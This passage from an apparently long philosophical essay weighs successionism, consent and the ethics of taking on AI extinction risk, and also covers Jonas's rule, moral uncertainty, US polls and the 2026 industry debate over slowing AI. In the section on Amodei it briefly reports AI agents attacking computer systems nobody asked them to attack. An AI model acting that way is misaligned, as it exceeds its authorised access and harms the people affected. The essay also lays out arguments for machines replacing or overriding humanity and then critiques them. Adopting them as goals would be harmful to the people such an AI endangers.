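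Patel put a version of this worry to Sutton. Calling the machines our descendants isn't enough, he said, because the Nazis were human too, and we would worry if we learned that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replied that people should avoid feeling entitled to control the future just because they were here first. He said children always grow up with values that seem strange to their grandparents, and he doubted that there are values everyone could agree on. Patel answered that parents who don't plan their children's careers still try to teach them honesty. By the end Sutton had accepted much of this and said people could try to pass on general principles.

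Faggella can say that he never wanted just any machine to take over, but he then has to explain what makes one worthy. He cites consciousness and "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. It is hard to find one quantity that a successor should have as much of as possible. Complexity is a plausible candidate, but one standard measure of it gives a page of random letters a higher score than a page of *Hamlet*. Nobody knows how to measure "potentia", which is the main reason it avoids such results.

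Alexander accepts that the future might not have to be human. In his optimistic story, AI systems have hopes and arguments of their own, make art we couldn't follow, and remember us fondly. But he doesn't expect this kind of AI to appear by default, and he thinks making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making an AI we could trust. If that is right, a successionist who cares which machines inherit the world has no reason to hurry. Faggella and Carson disagree completely about where AI should end up, but both should want engineers to learn how to give it good values first.

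### Whether it is prejudice to prefer people

During their argument, Page accused Musk of speciesism, an idea the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in the 1970s. A speciesist gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, as a racist does because of race. Singer was defending animals, but the principle seems to cover machines too. If an AI could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering because it ran on silicon.

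Alexander replies by imagining that astronomers discover an alien fleet on its way to Earth to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably just as conscious. Alexander bets that even Page would say we should defeat them if we found a clever way to do it. He adds that it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

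The philosopher Bernard Williams considered a harder case in "The Human Prejudice", where the aliens are wise and kind and conclude, after careful thought, that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought the only question left to ask a human who sided with them would be "Which side are you on?"

A successionist can object that people have said the same about loyalty to a race or a nation, often to excuse terrible things. Loyalty does have limits. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child to get the food. But this limit doesn't help the successionist much, because humans are the ones who die in the alien case and in a violent AI takeover, and they can resist without thinking that their own lives matter more than anyone else's.

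Declining to build a successor is a different case, because no machine exists yet whose interests we could ignore. On a person-affecting view, nobody loses anything. On the impersonal view, the lives the machines would have had do count, but so do the lives of the children people choose not to have, and we don't call a couple prejudiced for stopping at two children.

*Why I am not a successionist* goes further and expresses a preference for a future in which our actual descendants spread through space, even if they do so more slowly and create less total value than an AI would. It mentions the reply that anyone who is glad that apes evolved into humans should also welcome an accurate simulation of the same process running much faster. But humans can easily be glad of a process that produced them, and the apes might not have welcomed it.

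Sutton asks us to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe. Vox replies that value is always value *to* someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. Oscar can't give this reply if he thinks progress matters regardless of what it does for anyone. But people can adopt the point of view of the universe without accepting Sutton's conclusion. Sidgwick used that phrase to argue for impartiality between people, with one individual's good counting as much as another's. An impartial observer would give great weight to the deaths of eight billion people.

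### Killing people

Most people's main objection will be that killing people is wrong, whatever follows from it. Alexander thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property override questions about who is more advanced. If aliens want to kill us, he says, "they're not as superior to us as they think". He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't happen by force.

The objection based on a right to life doesn't fit into the break-even formula. The formula counts killing everyone only as a loss of value, which a long enough period of wonderful discoveries could make up for. If people have a right to life, discoveries can't make up for killing them. Someone who believes in that right could still welcome a future in which humans gradually chose to have fewer children while machines took over the research. No one would die early in that future, so people who hold the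 person-affecting view would also have little reason to object to it.

A successionist who cares only about total welfare might reply that the machines could be so happy and so numerous that their lives would outweigh ours. But if people kept the solar system, the machines could still have all but one of the Virgo Supercluster's 10¹³ stars. Even on a theory that counts only welfare, the gain from that one extra star would be a very small reason to kill eight billion people.

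The better reply is that humans might hold the machines back by controlling them, rather than by taking up room. Sutton seems to have this in mind when he asks, in a remark Landymore quotes, whether parents would want a button that could switch off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents don't have such a button, but the child is smaller than they are for about eighteen years, and after that society has laws and police. It would be reasonable to want similar safeguards for AI before giving up the button. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which he called "a very important point". An AI that killed everyone would fail that condition, even if it went on to discover a great deal.

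## Whether some people may risk everyone for progress

Sutton told Patel that nobody should impose the change to AI on people, and the same could be said about imposing a risk on them. Oscar or Ruth can use a break-even calculation to judge whether a gamble is good by their own values, but not whether they may take it on behalf of everyone else.

Bostrom compared launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A patient who accepts a 30% chance of dying in surgery may be making a sensible choice, and most people think she has a right to make it even if it isn't sensible. But a surgeon who thinks the same operation is worth the risk may not perform it on strangers without their consent, even if his calculations are correct and most of them would thank him afterwards.

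Surgeons operate without asking when a patient arrives unconscious and will die without help. Humanity differs from that patient because most of the eight billion people concerned are conscious and could be asked. This is a problem for anyone who would justify launching a dangerous technology without asking on the grounds that everyone alive is slowly dying.

People wouldn't all agree to the same risk. Bostrom's formula implies that an 80-year-old should accept a much higher risk than a 20-year-old, and some people would refuse any risk at all. Requiring unanimous consent for every risk is too strict, because a society that did so could never build a road. People accept the risks of traffic because nearly everyone it endangers also benefits from it, and because careless drivers have to pay for the harm they do. With a technology that might kill everyone, a few companies would impose the risk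 on everyone else, and if the worst happened, nobody would be alive to pay or receive compensation.

### Jonas's rule

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas set a very strict limit on how much a person may gamble with what belongs to others. He reasoned that every action is partly such a gamble, so forbidding them all would forbid nearly everything. But nobody may normally stake *everything* other people have, least of all their lives. He made an exception for a statesman who risks his nation's whole future in a war to save it from something unbearable. The statesman may not take the same risk to make a tolerable life splendid, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

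Jonas then limited the exception, arguing that no emergency permits anyone to stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". He thought an individual might have a right to commit suicide but humanity doesn't, and that no politician can assume future people would consent to never existing. The word "essence" extends the rule to technologies that would leave people alive but no longer able to take responsibility for anything.

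He had progress in mind when he wrote this. He argued that people mostly pursue large technological projects to improve a life that is already bearable, so they can't use the statesman's excuse. Oscar can't use it, because nobody needs a faster century of discovery to escape an unbearable life. Ruth might use it on behalf of people with terminal illnesses, but only for risks short of extinction.

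Read literally, the rule has the same problem as Kelly's, because it would forbid even the careful path, which always carries some risk. A more useful version forbids only adding to the risk of extinction for the sake of improvement. If the careful path has a 1% risk, this version allows a fast path with a risk of up to 1%. The Oscar who cares only how far progress finally gets would set the same limit, even though Jonas deeply distrusted people like him.

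### Deaths from declining

The best reply to Jonas is that not using a technology also exposes people to death without their consent. If the technology would have saved most of the people who die each day, a government that bans it makes a decision that leads to their deaths without asking them.

This reply does show that consent can't work as a veto. If one person's refusal could block a launch, another's could block the decision not to launch, and both options would be forbidden. Anyone who thinks the two options are different needs a reason other than consent.

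One possible reason is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A surgeon who refuses to cut up a healthy visitor for his organs lets five patients die, and hardly anyone blames her. Engineers who decline to build a dangerous machine similarly leave people with the illnesses they already had. But this reason is a better defense of engineers who decline to build the machine than of governments that forbid it. When officials stop a dying woman from taking an experimental drug, they are interfering with her, and she can fairly complain. Her complaint is strong because the drug endangers only her, and it would be much weaker if the drug might also start a plague.

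Another reason is that people can change their minds about waiting. If they leave the technology off this year, they can switch it on next year, when they know more. Those who die in the meantime lose that chance, which is a serious harm, but extinction would take it from everyone. This argument is weaker if the delay is likely to become permanent.

Jonas also replied, less appealingly, that death is good for humanity as a whole because it makes room for newcomers who see the world with fresh eyes. Ruth could answer that she would rather keep her mother. Jonas would also be making this judgement for other people, many of whom would prefer to live.

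If building a technology and declining it both impose a risk of death on everyone, people who want to decline it also owe the rest of us a justification. That justification gets harder to give as p, the probability that building it causes a catastrophe, falls. But a risk to everyone is also a reason to give everyone a say, so it doesn't follow that the builders may decide alone.

### Compton's limit

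Physicists had to consider a risk of this kind in 1942. At a meeting in Berkeley that summer, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would get hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who was directing much of the early work on the bomb. According to a 1959 magazine interview by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton decided to stop the project if the chance of disaster was more than about three in a million. The calculations supposedly gave a slightly lower number, so the work continued.

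Historians have good reasons to doubt this. The number appeared in a popular article 17 years after the event. Compton had told the story in his own memoir three years earlier without giving any such limit, and wrote there that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a chance of ending mankind. That sounds closer to Jonas's view than to accepting any risk below a set limit. Hans Bethe, who checked Teller's idea in 1942, later insisted that ignition was impossible and that probability didn't come into it. In a technical report finished in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Teller and two colleagues estimated how fast burning air would gain and lose energy, and found that it would lose energy faster. They gave a margin of safety rather than a probability, and recommended further work on the question.

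If Compton did set this limit, he was about 300 times as cautious as the Oscar who accepts 0.09%. With some 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. He also had something like the statesman's excuse, since he wanted to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first. But hardly anyone outside the project knew there was a risk to consider, so even with a very low limit, a few people would have been deciding in secret for everyone else.

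### When someone is unsure what progress is worth

A person may have to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept without knowing whether progress is valuable as an end in itself. Suppose a regulator, Nadia, is 95% confident that long-run welfare is what matters and 5% confident that it is the advance made in the next century. In the million-year example, the first view allows a risk of 0.09% and the second a risk of 90%.

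Nadia could score each option by each view and weight the scores by how likely she thinks each view is to be true. Or she could let the views vote, with votes in proportion to her confidence. If she runs both scales from 0 for failure to 1 for success, she gets these break-even risks:

| Confidence in the next-century view | Weighting | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 0.09% |
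| 40% | 36% | 0.09% |
| 60% | 54% | 90% |

If she weights each view by her confidence in it, a view she thinks is almost certainly false makes her accept about 50 times as much risk. If she uses voting instead, that view has no effect until it has more than half her confidence, after which it alone determines how much risk she accepts.

The weighted figures depend on the scales used. When Oscar mixed progress with welfare, he could set the scales by asking how many years of welfare he would give up for a century of faster discovery. Nadia can't do this because she is comparing rival theories, and a theory on which only progress matters provides no rate at which to trade welfare for progress.

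Measuring both views in years of life doesn't remove the problem. Suppose someone is nearly sure of the person-affecting view, and considers a technology that has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives people 1,400 years each instead of 40. On that view, the gamble gains an expected 0.9 × 1,400 − 40 = 1,220 years per person, or about 10¹³ years of life in total. On an impersonal view, if eight billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for a billion years, it loses about 8 × 10¹⁷ years in expectation. If she weights each view by its probability, she has to refuse the gamble even if she gives the impersonal view only one chance in 80,000 of being right. Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the general complaint in *Democratising Risk* that such methods tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh everything else once people assume a large future population.

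Weighting theories by their probability therefore favours whichever theory assigns the largest values to outcomes, whether it recommends caution or speed. If Nadia thought there was any chance that endless progress had infinite value, that possibility would outweigh all her other considerations.

Voting has the opposite fault, because it ignores how much is at stake. If she is 51% confident in a view on which launching is slightly better and 49% confident in one on which it is the worst crime in history, voting requires her to launch. Some philosophers try to fix weighting by rescaling each theory's scores so that they vary by the same amount across the options. When there are only two options, though, this makes the gap between them the same size for every theory, so the method gives the same answer as a vote.

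Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which each view has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain. Nadia's few progress delegates would lose a vote on the dangerous technology. They could offer their support on other questions in return for, say, more money for telescopes and mathematics, and the welfare delegates would probably accept, since they would give up little. This seems the most sensible way to treat a view that is probably wrong, because it gives the progress delegates something they want without accepting a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone. But nobody has agreed on the rules for the bargaining, and different rules could produce different deals.

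Nadia's doubt about whether progress has terminal value may matter less than it seems. The best version of Oscar's view is that discovery should go on for as long as possible. That view also allows a risk of only about 0.09%, so Nadia could know what to do even if she were completely unsure whether to believe it.

### Whose values set the terms

Nadia is still only one person, and other people would divide their confidence differently. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small group's values have had too much influence on how scholars think about existential risk. They call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say that it combines three uncommon beliefs:

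- It would be good to explore ways of living beyond the human (transhumanism).
- We should maximise the total amount of well-being (total utilitarianism).
- The far future should often decide what we do now (strong longtermism).

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

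Their best example is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By this definition, people who lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would people who all died in a nuclear war. People who use the term have already assumed that progress is enormously valuable, though they may think they are only measuring danger.

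Cremer and Kemp conclude that many more people should help decide "what risks are worth and not worth taking". They want scholars to state their moral assumptions and to study what causes catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction.

Critics often object that few researchers hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp reply that they are describing an ideal type, just as we can talk about capitalism even though capitalist countries differ. A more serious criticism is that people can worry about extinction without holding any of the three. Shulman and Thornley, for example, argue from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction. They think the disagreement starts when scholars also count some futures in which humanity survives as failures.

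They also concede that an unpopular view may be true. A harder problem for them is that future people can't vote. Voters who cared only about themselves might accept a risk of more than 25% for much longer lives, as Ruth did, whereas the longtermists would accept almost none. Giving more people a say could therefore make the decision more reckless. A majority also can't consent for the minority. If 60% of the world voted for a 10% risk, the expected deaths among the 3.2 billion people who lost the vote would be 320 million.

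Still, the basic complaint seems right. It applies more strongly to companies than to scholars because a company with unusual values can deploy technology that could endanger everyone, rather than just publish a paper.

### What people tell pollsters

There has been no world vote, but pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of US adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

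Other surveys give similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, and are optimistic about its scientific advances. An earlier survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), questioned 2,000 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind it, reported that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. That figure combines people who want to wait with people who want a ban, and the two groups might disagree sharply later.

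The wording of these questions limits what we can learn from them. Someone who would accept a 1% risk of extinction and someone who would accept none could both say they were "very concerned". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes about two-thirds of respondents as seeing a moderate risk, but "moderate" may mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. Quinnipiac's question on standards mentions slower development as the drawback, and people might answer differently if it mentioned delayed cures. The autumn polls also followed weeks of alarming news about AI, and all of them asked only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people at risk.

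Whether people fear extinction is also a different question from whether they would mind machines taking our place. The AP-NORC poll comes closer to the second question. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting technological innovation. These results are hard to reconcile with much public support for the successionists.

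People's views on extinction itself depend a lot on what they are asked to imagine. In a 2019 study by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States generally thought that human extinction should be prevented. But most didn't think it was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone and let the survivors recover. More people did when asked to think about the long-term consequences or told that the future would otherwise be wonderful. So most people seem to start out fairly close to Ruth's person-affecting view, and some move away from it once somebody describes what would be lost.

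### Ends and means in the dispute over pace

The people who build AI argued publicly about its pace for much of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if this ever became necessary. They didn't say that anyone should use these tools yet. The signatories listed by SmarterX, which runs an AI podcast, include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

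Amodei went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says he works on AI because it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create a world of abundance. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He now wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. These are all Ruth's kind of reasons, though Oscar might like Amodei's claim that technology has "uplifted and ennobled humanity".

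In November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He thinks careful builders can make the risk very small. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that takes the probability of disaster as given, but somebody still has to decide how small is small enough. Amodei would leave that partly to the law. According to VandeHei and Allen (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026), he suggested independent audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. He opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, a promise that someone who valued progress regardless of its consequences would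 have no reason to make.

His allies also argued about means. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, because even a well-designed system might become impossible to control. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came closest to denying that progress is an end in itself. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes him as saying that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it is helping humanity and under human control. He added that a handful of organisations shouldn't control the effort.

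The opponents mostly said that new rules would do little for safety or would cost too much:

| Argument against a coordinated slowdown | Who made it | What it aims to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already face liability and have reason to be careful | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | Safety |
| Market forces are enough, and we can have both innovation and safety | Jensen Huang of Nvidia | Safety and useful products |
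| Only giant companies could afford the rules | David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump | Competition |
| China would gain an advantage | Donald Trump | National power |

Sacks has a point about fixed costs, since a safety audit that OpenAI could easily afford could ruin a company of ten people. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also prefers product liability to a system of official approval. Liability works for ordinary harms but fails for the largest ones, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a company is worth $1 trillion and might do $10 trillion of damage, the threat of a lawsuit gives it about a tenth of the reason to be careful that it should have. If it might kill everyone, the threat gives it almost none, because nobody would be left to sue.

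Another argument for accepting the risk is that China would build the same technology even if the United States didn't. If so, American restraint wouldn't protect the people who never agreed to the risk. This weakens the objection from consent, but only to the extent that China really would go ahead. Racing also leaves both countries less time to make the technology safe.

Some critics of the slowdown objected to who was asking for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's company is winning that race. Three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so this objection would remain even if every number in Amodei's plan were right.

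Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Elon Musk also took part, and all three called for more oversight or a slower pace. None of the eleven prominent people on the two sides defended faster progress as good in itself in these exchanges. Musk came closest, in a separate October post about spreading superintelligence to the stars. The people who clearly treat progress as an end are the successionists and some effective accelerationists, though even Verdon often talks about saving lives.

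Public arguments are weak evidence of private motives, though. Only 8% of Americans think AI is developing too slowly, so someone who values discovery for its own sake would persuade more people by talking about practical benefits, such as cancer treatments.
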